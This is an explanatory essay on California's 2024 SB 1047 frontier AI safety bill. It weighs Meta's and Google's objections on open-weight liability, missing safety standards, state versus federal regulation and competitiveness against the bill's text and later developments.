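# Meta's and Google's opposition to California's SB 1047

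## What SB 1047 required and how Meta and Google came out against it

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill on the largest and most expensive AI models. Its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wanted the companies that train such models to test them for catastrophic dangers, take precautions, and answer to the state's attorney general if they did not. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Much of the technology industry opposed it. For most of that summer, other large AI developers let trade associations speak for them or asked for changes, while Google and Meta, the owner of Facebook, sent lawmakers their own letters opposing the bill.

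### Open weights and fine-tuning

A large AI model consists mostly of weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access to the model, or publish them, which makes the model "open-weight". Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own hardware and alter it, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Many people in the 2024 debate called such models "open source". Meta had gone further than its competitors in releasing them. Users had downloaded its Llama models more than 300 million times, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*.

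Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on new data, and it takes far less computing than the original training. OpenAI told its customers that a model's behavior begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, a figure that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) cited in its analysis of the bill. People may fine-tune a model to suit their business or to remove the model's safeguards.

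### The models and harms in question

The version of the bill closest to the companies' letters is the one the Assembly privacy committee considered on 18 June 2024. It applied to "covered models". A newly trained model was covered if its training took more than 10^26 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and that computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. The committee's staff estimated that the most advanced models of the time had used about a tenth as much computing, so the bill would have covered none of them.

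A company could also create a covered model by fine-tuning an existing one with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. The company then became the new model's developer and took over responsibility for it. A model fine-tuned with fewer operations was only a "covered model derivative", as was an unmodified copy or a copy combined with other software. The original developer had to account for the risks of derivatives too. Because the fine-tuning threshold was 30 percent of the minimum for a covered model, someone else could retrain a downloaded model heavily before becoming responsible for it. From 2027, a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, could have changed both computing thresholds but not the $100 million threshold.

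The bill aimed at four kinds of "critical harm" that a model might cause or enable:

- mass casualties from the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, in one incident or several related ones;
- the same toll from a model acting autonomously in a way that would be a serious or violent felony if a human did it;
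- other harms to public safety and security of comparable gravity.

The bill did not count harm that came from information already public. It also did not cover privacy, discrimination or deepfakes, which other California bills addressed that year.

### Duties, shutdown and the release ban

Developers had to do most of the work before training a model. They had to secure it against theft and misuse, make sure they could fully shut it down, and put in place a written safety and security protocol. The protocol had to name the tests the developer would run, describe how those tests accounted for later modification of the model by other people, and set out the conditions for a shutdown. It also had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model or derivative posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under the bill, reasonable assurance did not mean full or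 practical certainty. Senior staff had to ensure that the company followed the protocol, and the developer had to give a copy to the Frontier Model Division.

A full shutdown meant stopping the training of a covered model, its operation, or the operation of all derivatives that the developer controlled. The word "controlled" mattered to open-weight developers. An unmodified copy counted as a derivative, so the shutdown duty did not cover copies on other people's computers.

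Before releasing a model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm, add reasonable safeguards and, as far as reasonably possible, make the model's actions traceable to it. From 2028 the developer would also have needed a certificate from an accredited outside auditor. The developer could not release the model or put it to commercial or public use if there remained an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative could cause or enable a critical harm. Unlike the shutdown duty, this ban had no exception for derivatives outside the developer's control. The bill also required yearly certification under penalty of perjury, reports of safety incidents within 72 hours, and protection for whistleblowers.

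The bill also required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer who bought enough computing to train a covered model, and to be able to shut down that customer's resources. This applied to clusters with a peak capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. At full capacity, a cluster of that size would reach 10^26 operations in a little under twelve days. Google both trains models and rents out computing, so the bill could have applied to it in both roles.

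### Penalties

Only the attorney general could sue. If the attorney general had reasonable cause to believe that someone had violated the act, they could ask a court for an injunction, deletion of the model and its weights, a full shutdown, or damages on behalf of people harmed. According to the committee's analysis, these remedies were limited to cases of actual harm or an imminent risk or threat to public safety.

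The attorney general could also seek a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor, for a first violation, and up to 30 percent for any later one. For a model that cost $100 million excluding labor, the maximum penalty would be $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for any later one. The analysis describes the penalty after the sentence about harm and imminent risk, so it is unclear whether the same condition applied to the penalty.

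Wiener gave a narrow account of these provisions to the Assembly Judiciary Committee on 2 July. According to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024), he said the state could sue a developer only if the developer had skipped the required testing or some other duty and a catastrophe had followed. He added that existing tort law already let any injured person sue over any model, large or small.

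Anthropic, the San Francisco company behind the Claude models, thought the bill went further. In a letter of 23 July, it asked for a law that held companies responsible for catastrophes they had caused, rather than "pre-harm enforcement", or legal action before a model has hurt anyone. The June text supports Anthropic's reading, since it allowed a court to act on an imminent risk alone.

### From February to July 2024

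Wiener's office began consulting on the idea in early 2023 and published a detailed outline that September. He introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, with three advocacy groups as sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) heard the bill on 2 April, and the full Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May.

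The bill changed considerably once it reached the Assembly. At the privacy committee's hearing on 18 June (transcript in CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2024), Wiener accepted a long set of amendments, some of which addressed industry complaints. The committee redrafted "full shutdown" so that a developer could build the capability into the hardware that runs a model, and so that the duty did not cover derivatives outside the developer's control. It also removed the "limited duty exemption", which would have let a developer avoid most of the bill's requirements by certifying that a model had no hazardous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce had called that scheme a catch-22, because a developer had to judge the model before training it.

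Other amendments made the bill stricter. The earlier text required developers to "refrain" from releasing a dangerous model. The committee worried that this might only mean they had to try, so it replaced the wording with a plain prohibition. It also made outside audits mandatory from 2028 and closed a loophole that would have let a developer copy its own model to other machines and claim the copy was exempt.

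Wiener agreed in the Judiciary Committee to restructure the enforcement section and widen the whistleblower protections. The committee approved the bill on 2 July and sent it to the Appropriations Committee. The larger changes, including a new legal standard of care, came only in August.

### The two letters

Rob Sherman, Meta's vice president and deputy chief privacy officer for policy, wrote the company's letter to Wiener. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* describes a five-page document sent on a Tuesday, and The Markup dates it to June. The most likely date is 25 June, a week after the privacy committee's hearing. If so, the narrower shutdown duty was already public when Sherman wrote.

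Sherman began by saying that Meta shared Wiener's aim of developing the most capable models safely and responsibly. In a sentence quoted by Lacourt (2024), in *[US] Californian AI safety bill moving forward despite challenges*, he argued that the bill would make AI less safe, endanger the open models on which startups and small businesses rely, depend on standards that do not exist, and fragment regulation. Wiener replied the same day, saying that the bill did not cover startups or ban open sourcing. According to the Examiner, Meta had not publicly opposed state-level AI regulation before.

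In early August, a second Meta official, state policy manager Kevin McKinley, repeated the company's position to the editorial board of the Los Angeles Times. He said Meta agreed with the goals Wiener described but remained concerned about innovation, particularly open source. He also called SB 1047 "actually a really hard bill to red line and fix", according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). Anthropic, by contrast, had sent in a list of changes about two weeks earlier.

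Much less of Google's letter is on record. The Markup quotes only one clause, which says the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment". It describes the letter as lengthy and addressed to lawmakers, but gives no date, signatory or named recipient. The article appeared just before the Appropriations Committee's vote of 15 August, so Google must have been writing about the bill as it stood before that month's amendments. The quoted clause does not include Google's reasons, which cannot be assumed to match Meta's. The rest of this account relies on press extracts for both letters, because the extracts were published without the full texts.

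The Markup also noticed that Meta and Google had both said little about the whistleblower protections. When its reporter asked about them, Google declined to comment and Meta declined to make McKinley available.

### Trade associations

No representative of Meta or Google spoke at the hearings on 18 June and 2 July, and neither company is on the privacy committee's list of registered opponents. The list has 19 organizations, most of them trade and business groups. Some, such as the California Land Title Association, have little to do with AI. A lead witness for the Chamber of Commerce testified against the bill at both hearings. TechNet, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress also registered opposition at both.

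TechNet is the group most clearly linked to the two companies. The journalist Lovely (2024), in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, lists Google and Meta among its members, along with Amazon, Apple, OpenAI and Anthropic. TechNet and similar groups argued that the federal government was already dealing with AI safety and that California should wait for national standards.

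Such statements do not necessarily reflect each member's own views, because an association speaks for a range of firms and may press points that a given member would not. Anthropic, for example, belonged to TechNet, which opposed the bill outright, but offered in its own letter to support the bill with amendments. The Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of associations, warned of "potential criminal liability" for developers, and its witness told the Judiciary Committee that the bill made certain developers guarantee they could prevent harm. Wiener rejected both points. He said the criminal exposure was an ordinary perjury clause for people who lie to the state on purpose, and that the bill asked for no guarantee. Neither claim appears in the passages that the press quoted from Meta's and Google's letters. After the August amendments, the coalition argued in a letter of 23 August,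 published by CCIA (2024), that the bill's effects went far beyond "Big Tech".

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, asked in June whether SB 1047 would end the Californian technology industry, and predicted that without open-source AI "AI start-ups will just die" while Meta would be fine. He made these public remarks on his own behalf, and they were much starker than anything quoted from Sherman's letter.

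## Open-weight models and responsibility for what other people do with them

Meta's main objection concerned open weights. Sherman told Wiener that the bill placed "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", in words that the Washington Examiner quoted. He also complained of "disproportionate obligations on model developers", because a developer might have to answer for how someone else used its technology, according to GovTech's *Some in Industry Push Back Against California’s AI Regulations*, a reprint from the San Francisco Chronicle. In full, the argument has five steps:

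1. A developer cannot control a model once its weights are public.
2. SB 1047 nevertheless made the developer answerable for derivatives, including copies that other people had modified.
3. The developer cannot give reasonable assurance about those copies.
4. A prudent developer will therefore keep its weights private.
5. Fewer open releases would hurt startups and make AI less safe.

In his published statements, Sherman objected to the obligations on developers and argued that the bill would discourage open releases and harm startups and safety. Other critics made most of the points about control and assurance, but Meta's conclusion does not follow without those points.

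### Control after release

Neither side disputed that a developer loses control of published weights. A group of startups made the point in a letter described in Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*, and Wiener accepted it. In *An Open Letter to the AI Community*, dated 20 May 2024, he wrote that developers had to be able to shut down a model only while they still possessed it. He repeated this in August 2024 in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, addressed to Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat who opposed the bill.

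Some critics, the best known of whom was Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, continued to argue that the "kill switch" would end open-source AI. The June wording gave them some grounds. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) points out that the definition of a full shutdown covered only those derivatives "controlled by a developer", but also listed "a covered model" without that limit. A reader could take this to include a model already running on other people's computers. The Assembly privacy committee did not intend this, and its staff wrote that downloaded models would not contain "an immutable kill switch". The legislature later settled the matter by adding the same limit to "a covered model".

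The shutdown duty therefore does little to support Meta's argument. A developer does control whether to publish a model. The bill's ban on risky releases applied to that decision and covered the risk from copies that other people might modify.

### Responsibility for modified copies

Meta was right that the bill made developers responsible for derivatives, including copies that other people had fine-tuned with fewer than 3 × 10^25 operations. In Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee estimated that 10^26 operations cost roughly $100 million in mid-2024. By that estimate, someone could spend almost $30 million retraining a downloaded model, and the company that first trained it would still be responsible. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who defended the bill, wrote in *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047* that for someone building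 on a large Llama model, safety was "Meta's issue and not yours".

Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection questioned this arrangement in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The original developer would have to guarantee a model's safety even after retraining that used nearly a third as much computing as the original training. "It is not clear that this is possible," they wrote. They pointed out that 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), can begin to change a model's behavior. Leaked specifications suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, roughly 65 million times as many. The committee's remedy was to let a state agency revise the threshold from 2027.

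A lower threshold would have helped Meta, but it would also have moved the burden onto people who fine-tune models, many of whom work at the startups Meta said it wanted to protect. Wiener chose to shield them in August by adding a permanent minimum of $10 million in fine-tuning costs. Nathan Calvin, who was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that anyone who spent less would have no obligations under the bill.

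Under SB 1047, being responsible for a derivative model did not make a developer liable for all the damage it caused. Wiener wrote in May that he had rejected automatic liability, and the attorney general would have to show that the developer had failed in one of its own duties. CalMatters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024) reports Meta's argument that developers would fear being held responsible for "all the ways their code might be used by others". As a description of the bill, this is too broad because it leaves out the limit to critical harms and the need to show a breach.

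The two sides still disagreed about who should bear the risk. The California Chamber of Commerce, in a letter the committee quoted, wanted liability to rest with the user who intended the harm. Calvin told the Chronicle that a company imposing a severe risk on the public "without good justification" should be prepared to take responsibility for the consequences. Both sides used cars as an analogy. Anjney Midha, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, compared the bill to making car manufacturers liable for every accident in a car that its driver had modified. Ahmed Banafa, a professor at San José State University, compared a harmful model to a car with faulty seat belts, for which the manufacturer pays.

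Neither comparison fits SB 1047 well. The bill would have required developers to take reasonable precautions against modifications they could expect, but it would not have made them liable for every accident. A model whose safeguards someone has deliberately removed is also not simply a defective product.

### What "reasonable assurance" required

Critics often said the bill required near certainty. Midha said it would be impossible to prove a program totally safe, and a group of Caltech researchers called the task "virtually impossible". Brookings answered by quoting the bill, which said reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". Wiener had also written that developers would have to mitigate the risk of catastrophe, not eliminate it.

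This reply refutes the claim that the bill demanded proof, but it does not fully answer Meta's objection. A developer still needs some basis for confidence about copies of its model that it will never see, and whether it can have one depends on what the model can do.

Before releasing a model, a developer can remove its safeguards and test whether it has dangerous abilities. The results give the developer evidence about other people's copies without requiring control over them. Wiener said that a developer whose tests showed no signs of extremely hazardous capabilities was "in the clear". The evidence would still be limited, because a company can imitate cheap modifications much more easily than it can try everything a well-funded laboratory might do with $30 million of computing.

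The situation is different for a model that could give serious help with a biological weapon or a major cyberattack, which is the kind of model Wiener had in mind when he wrote the bill. Refusals trained into an open-weight model offer little protection because other people can remove them. Brookings conceded that the bill would make open release harder if a jury found that publishing such a model without restriction fell short of reasonable care. In that case, the third step of Meta's argument is correct, and the developer could not lawfully have released the model.

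### A $500 million attack with a modified model

A company could publish the weights of a covered model, and someone could then download a copy, cheaply remove its safeguards, and use it in a cyberattack on an electricity grid that causes $500 million of damage.

The attacker would face ordinary criminal and civil law. SB 1047 would impose no additional liability on them, because they had used far too little computing power to count as a developer under the bill. Under the June text, the modified copy was a derivative, and the company that trained the original model remained responsible for guarding against the risks posed by the copy.

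To win damages from the company, the attorney general would have to show that a critical harm had occurred. An attack on a power grid that caused at least $500 million in damage could qualify, because the grid is critical infrastructure. The company could argue that the model had only repeated publicly available information, since the bill excluded harms caused by such information. The attorney general would also have to connect the model to the attack and show that the company had broken a duty, for example by skipping tests, ignoring their results, or releasing the model despite an unreasonable risk.

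Much would depend on the company's records. If it had tested copies without safeguards and found that they gave attackers little help, it would have a good defense despite the attack. If its tests had shown that a modified copy could plan attacks on power grids, it would have had no right to publish the weights.

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), made the state's case harder to prove in some respects. The model now had to cause or "materially enable" the harm. In a cyberattack, it had to carry out the attack or provide precise instructions. Calvin explained that the company would not be liable if the attacker could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch. A court judging the company's care could consider how good its safety protocol was, whether the company had followed it, and how its precautions compared with those of similar developers.

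The final text also has a gap that matters in this case. It counts a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so, read literally, it excludes models that were fine-tuned cheaply. This was probably a drafting error, since Calvin described the $10 million minimum as protection for people who fine-tune models, not for the original developer. The gap would not necessarily have protected the company from liability, because the attorney general could still have argued that the original model had materially enabled the attack.

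A license would not have protected the company either, because the final text voided contract terms that shifted liability under the act to users in exchange for access. Damages would probably have been the largest cost, since the maximum first fine for a $100 million model was only a fiftieth of the loss in this example. Anyone injured in the attack could also have sued the company under tort law, with or without SB 1047.

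### Whether developers would have kept their weights private

Meta could have released Llama 3.1 405B under SB 1047 without taking on any of the duties of a covered model's developer. Lee described the model, which came out in July 2024, as by far the most powerful open-weight model up to that time. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train it, or 38 percent of the bill's threshold. At Lee's price for computing, that would have cost about $38 million, also well short of the bill's $100 million condition. Fine-tuning it with another 3 × 10^25 operations would not have produced a covered model either, because the fine-tuning rule applied only to models that were already covered.

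Meta was concerned about later models. Lee thought its next generation could easily pass 10^26 operations, and he expected the company's lawyers to be cautious. He said the bill left it unclear whether a developer could cite a model's benefits to show that a risk was reasonable. For example, a model might help one group attack computer networks but help many more people defend them. A careful lawyer would advise against release if the law could be read in several ways and some of those readings would be very expensive for the company.

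Lee objected to this with the example of a truck, which someone can turn into a bomb with fertilizer and diesel fuel. If manufacturers had to certify that nobody would use their trucks for critical harm, they might be unable to sell any, even though trucks are plainly worth having. The example is good at showing why benefits should be weighed against risks, but it exaggerates the duty SB 1047 would have imposed. The bill was concerned with unreasonable risk and would not have required developers to promise that no one would ever misuse a model.

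Mowshowitz accepted that the bill might stop some releases and saw no problem with that. "If SB 1047 stops them, that's a sign that they should have been stopped," he told Lee. Lee agreed for models that threaten human survival, but not for those with more ordinary risks. Mowshowitz's argument works only if the law distinguishes between the two and companies' lawyers can apply the distinction. If lawyers block a release because they cannot predict how a court would rule, that is little evidence that the model is dangerous.

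Wiener denied throughout that he was banning open source. In his July reply to Andreessen Horowitz and the startup accelerator Y Combinator, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), he called the claim of an effective ban false. In his May letter he was more careful, promising to protect open sourcing "in the vast majority of cases", which leaves room for exceptions. Sherman's published objection was that the bill would discourage open releases, and Wiener's denial of a ban does not answer it. It is plausible that Meta would have held back some models above the threshold. The objection is much weaker for smaller models, which the bill left alone.

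Google had less at stake than Meta because its main models, the Gemini family, are closed, so it can monitor their use and cut off customers who misuse them. It also publishes the smaller Gemma models with open weights and has long shared AI tools, including, as CalMatters mentions, BERT, a language model released in 2018, and the programming library TensorFlow. The one published clause of Google's letter does not address how to divide responsibility among developers, the businesses that deploy models, and users.

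### Startups and safety

Sherman's warning about startups and safety, quoted in ABC News' *California considers unique safety regulations for AI companies*, combines two claims that need separate evidence.

The claim about startups had wide support. Meta told the Los Angeles Times that Llama 3 had 20 million downloads in the four months after its release. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said at a Y Combinator event that open-weight models let more small companies bring their ideas to market. Lofgren, in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats, wrote that smaller companies had access to advanced models because bigger companies shared them, and that liability for other people's misuse would reduce such sharing. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024), which build or host open software and models, supported the goal of responsible AI but asked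 Wiener to change the bill so it would not harm the open-source community.

Yann LeCun, whom Fortune (2024) listed among the prominent researchers opposed to the bill, went further in his warnings. His personal prediction that AI startups would die without open-source AI depends on open models disappearing. Under SB 1047, startups could have kept using Llama 3.1 and any other open model below the threshold. Lee made the more measured forecast that the best models would be closed and the open ones much weaker. That would still have been a serious loss for companies that could not afford to train their own.

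It is harder to judge whether open weights make AI safer. The committee's staff noted that independent experts can examine an open model but not the workings of a closed one, and that bad actors can alter an open model more easily. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued that open release would keep power from concentrating in a few companies and spread the technology "more evenly and safely across society". Accountable AI's *SB 1047* found this argument strong and added that Meta's self-interest did not make it wrong.

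Newer evidence on the risk of misuse comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), which measured the gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones. The delay gives defenders who use closed models some time to find and repair weaknesses. But abilities now available only on a company's servers may be in freely downloadable models about half a year later, when no company can withdraw them.

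That risk counts against Sherman's claim in its simple form, because attackers can download the same models as everyone else. It is a weaker argument for SB 1047, because many cyberattacks fall far short of the catastrophes in the bill, and cheap models may have cost too little to train for the bill to cover them. Many of the leading open models also now come from China. Meta's claim depends on defenders gaining more from open weights than attackers do. Lee thought the defensive uses might vastly outweigh the offensive ones, but a gap in ability between open and closed models does not show which side gains more.

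## Missing safety standards, state regulation and California's competitiveness

Meta's other objections applied equally to developers that did not publish their weights. Sherman told Wiener that SB 1047 relied on standards that did not exist, would fragment regulation, and would deter innovation in California. The last objection is close to the only complaint on record from Google.

### Safety tests that nobody had agreed on

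According to the Washington Examiner, Sherman wrote that there were "no existing benchmarks" for the safety testing the bill contemplated. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, which lets different people test a model and compare results. He added that industry and governments were still working out which benchmarks to use. Without an agreed test, a company cannot know whether it has passed. Two trade associations for software and consumer technology firms, SIIA and CTA (2024), made the same argument when they asked Newsom for a veto. They wrote that the bill assumed developers could assure the safety of their models, and therefore that standards existed for measuring the risk.

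SB 1047 set no benchmark. Each developer had to choose its own tests and describe them in its safety and security protocol in enough detail for an outsider to repeat them. Developers also had to consider guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, and other reputable bodies. An earlier draft required them to "implement all covered guidance", including industry best practices, but the Assembly privacy committee removed that wording in June. In the letter that House Science Committee Democrats published in August, Lofgren still complained that firms would have to follow guidance nobody had written, an objection that fits the earlier draft better than the amended bill.

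A narrower version of Sherman's point is still correct. The bill required tests "sufficient to provide reasonable assurance" that neither the model nor its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk, but there was no agreed way to tell when a test was sufficient.

Wiener replied that the large developers had already promised to do this testing. In July 2023, Google, Meta and five other companies made these promises in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). They agreed to test their systems before release, partly through independent experts, for biological, cyber and other risks.

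In May 2024, about five weeks before Sherman's letter, both companies signed a more specific set of promises, the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Sixteen companies promised to define thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds. According to the text, "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". This is hard to reconcile with Sherman's objection, because Meta could not have kept its own promise if no adequate test existed.

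Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had published its approach a few days earlier, on 17 May. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) announced a set of "Critical Capability Levels", the minimum capabilities a model would need to play a part in severe harm. *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (Google DeepMind, 2024) applied these levels to autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. DeepMind planned to test its models periodically and to tighten security or restrict access as they approached a level. But it had not finished the tests. DeepMind wrote in the announcement that it "will develop suites of model evaluations", which supports Sherman's description of the state of the science.

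Meta published its own framework on 3 February 2025, seven months after Sherman's letter. The company starts from catastrophic outcomes and works out how an attacker might cause them. According to IoT World Today's *Meta Plans to Limit Release of Risky AI Systems*, a model poses "critical" risk if it would uniquely enable one of these scenarios. It poses "high" risk if it would help significantly without enabling the attack. Under the *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)*, Meta stops development if it cannot mitigate a critical risk.

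That rule resembles the bill's ban on risky releases, except that Meta decides how much risk is too much. A model that gave attackers significant help would not reach Meta's critical threshold unless it also uniquely enabled the attack, but a Californian court might have called the same risk unreasonable. Meta can also rewrite its framework, as it did when *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* added loss of control over AI to the cyber, chemical and biological risks. The Seoul signatories reserved the same freedom to change their approaches, provided they explained the changes publicly.

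The voluntary commitments show that companies could write a protocol and run tests, but not that they could predict whether a court would accept those tests. Under SB 1047, a wrong guess could have led to an injunction or a fine. The best reply to this part of Meta's argument is that courts in ordinary negligence cases judge people's precautions without an official test for every danger. The June text would have required a state office to draft jury instructions for comparing a developer's protocol with those of similar developers, so a company that ran the best tests available would have had a good, though not certain, defense.

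Standards have advanced since 2024, but mostly on what to test for. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI, found that companies' biological thresholds differed only slightly. They depend on whether a model would significantly help people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or use a biological threat. But METR's *Common Elements* (2025), an independent evaluator's comparison of company frameworks, reported no consensus on how much risk is acceptable.

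The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) says that thresholds are hard to set partly because AI changes quickly and people's understanding of its risks is at an early stage. Sherman's factual claim has held up better than the conclusion he drew from it. More than two years later, there still appears to be no agreed test of whether a model is safe enough to release, and developers have kept releasing models based on tests they chose themselves.

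### One federal law or many state laws

The published extract of Sherman's letter, which Lacourt quotes, mentions "regulatory fragmentation" without explaining it. Other opponents explained the concern. A developer usually trains one model for the whole country. If several states set different thresholds, tests and reporting deadlines, the developer must follow all of them or build to the strictest, in which case one state's legislature in effect makes policy for the other 49. OpenAI, which came out against the bill in August, warned of a confusing patchwork, according to *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger* (Brice, 2024). It also told Wiener that the federal government should handle serious AI risks because they were matters of national security. In a September letter published by CCIA, a coalition asking for a veto called these "global issues warranting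 federal solutions".

This is a good argument for a federal law, but it counts against a state law only if a federal one is coming or the state law would conflict with existing rules. In 2024 there were few rules for SB 1047 to conflict with. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that the bill was inconsistent with federal regulations, but Wiener had deliberately matched them in places. For example, the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations also appeared in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

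Wiener told Lovely that he would prefer "one strong federal law", and he wrote to OpenAI that ideally Congress would deal with the matter, according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. But he did not expect Congress to act. Apart from the law on TikTok, he said, Congress had not meaningfully regulated technology in decades, and California had passed its own laws on data privacy and net neutrality in the meantime. He also pointed out that the Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's order. The trade associations wanted California to wait for national standards, but the work on those standards depended on that order.

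Governor Newsom vetoed the bill but did not accept that AI safety was a purely federal matter. Newsom (2024) wrote in his veto message that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. He also rejected the view that the state had no role in regulating AI's possible effects on national security.

Wiener's prediction about Congress proved right, as it had still not legislated on AI safety by February 2026. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. That year House Republicans proposed a 10-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, which California House Democrats opposed in a letter to the Senate. The ban did not become law, but Republicans were trying to revive it in February 2026, when Wiener called their approach "ham handed", according to Route Fifty's *California senator dings ‘ham handed’ approach to AI preemption* (2026). By then Trump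 had also issued an executive order discouraging state regulation.

As of early December 2026, still no federal statute appears to impose safety duties on developers of frontier models. A ban on state laws would end the patchwork, but it would leave nothing in their place unless Congress passed its own rules at the same time. Meta's objection supports replacing state laws with a federal one, but it does not by itself support waiting indefinitely. As a compromise, Wiener now says California's later and lighter law, SB 53, would make a good national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

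### Would companies have left California?

Google predicted that the bill would make California one of the world's "least favorable jurisdictions" for developing and deploying AI. Meta said in The Markup that the bill would "deter AI innovation in California". Neither phrase makes clear whether companies would leave the state, stay but keep products off the Californian market, or lose ground to foreign rivals.

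Others were more explicit about companies leaving California. Y Combinator said that innovators would have a "massive incentive" to leave because companies elsewhere would be free of the bill's burden, and OpenAI suggested that companies would go. In his July reply to Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz, Wiener called this false because the bill would apply to any developer doing business in California, wherever it had its headquarters. The June definition of a developer supports him, since it refers to whoever trains a covered model without specifying where. A laboratory that moved to Austin would have had the same duties as before unless it also gave up its Californian customers. Google's prediction is therefore weak as a claim about where to develop AI.

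Wiener also cited California's 2018 privacy law as a precedent. He told an audience at Y Combinator that when it passed, people in the industry had said everyone would leave. "That did not happen," he said. Newsom's veto message gives him some support, since it said that California, six years after that law, was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. But the comparison is limited because the privacy law regulated how companies handle personal data, while SB 1047 could have stopped a company from releasing its most valuable product. It is also impossible to count the companies that might have started in California under different laws.

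There is no good evidence yet that SB 53 has driven AI companies or investment out of California, or that it has kept them there. It has been in force only since 1 January 2026, and companies plan offices and data centers years ahead. It is also a poor guide to what SB 1047 would have done, because it is a much lighter law. According to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, SB 53 requires the largest companies to publish their safety protocols and report the most critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. A company that stays under those rules might still have left under SB 1047's ban on risky releases. If some companies did leave, it would be hard to separate the law's effect from those of taxes, rents and electricity prices.

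### Would companies have withheld their models?

Lofgren thought companies might "simply not release models in California". She cited Meta, which had decided in July 2024 not to release advanced multimodal models (which handle images and other media as well as text) in the European Union. The decision shows that a large company will forgo a rich market when it dislikes the rules there, so the threat was credible. But Lofgren attributed the decision to Europe's "precautionary rules" in general and named none that resembled SB 1047.

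California would also have been harder to leave out. If Wiener was right that the law covered any developer doing business in the state, Meta could not have escaped it by withholding a new model from Californians while still running Facebook there. The June text did not limit its ban on risky releases to releases in California, and people in any state can download published weights. Google and Meta, which have their headquarters in California, would realistically have had to either comply or not release the model anywhere. A worldwide delay would have hurt them, but it would not have put Californian companies at a particular disadvantage against competitors in other states.

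### Would foreign rivals have gained?

SIIA and CTA warned that the bill would direct users to "less safe foreign models". Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and a co-founder of the AI company Databricks, told The Markup that if SB 1047 passed, open models from overseas, probably from China, would overtake American ones within a year. In August 2024, three of the six best open models already came from China, according to Chatbot Arena, a ranking that Stoica had helped devise.

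Newsom vetoed the bill, and Chinese open models took the lead anyway, according to the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka, writing in December 2026.

This does not refute Stoica, who predicted what would happen if the bill became law. The bill never did, and American open models might have fallen behind sooner or further if it had. Raschka was also writing well after Stoica's one-year deadline. But China's lead does show that American open models could fall behind without SB 1047. Anyone who blames regulation for such a loss has to show how much it would have added to a trend that was under way without it.

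The argument about foreign rivals is stronger when it concerns enforcement. SB 1047 would have treated a Chinese developer doing business in California the same as Meta. But the attorney general could easily have sued Meta, which is based in Menlo Park, and would have struggled to collect a fine from a Beijing laboratory that had no Californian office and only posted its weights online. Californians could have downloaded that laboratory's model before Meta finished its legal review of a competing one.

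## The August amendments, the veto and what the companies said afterwards

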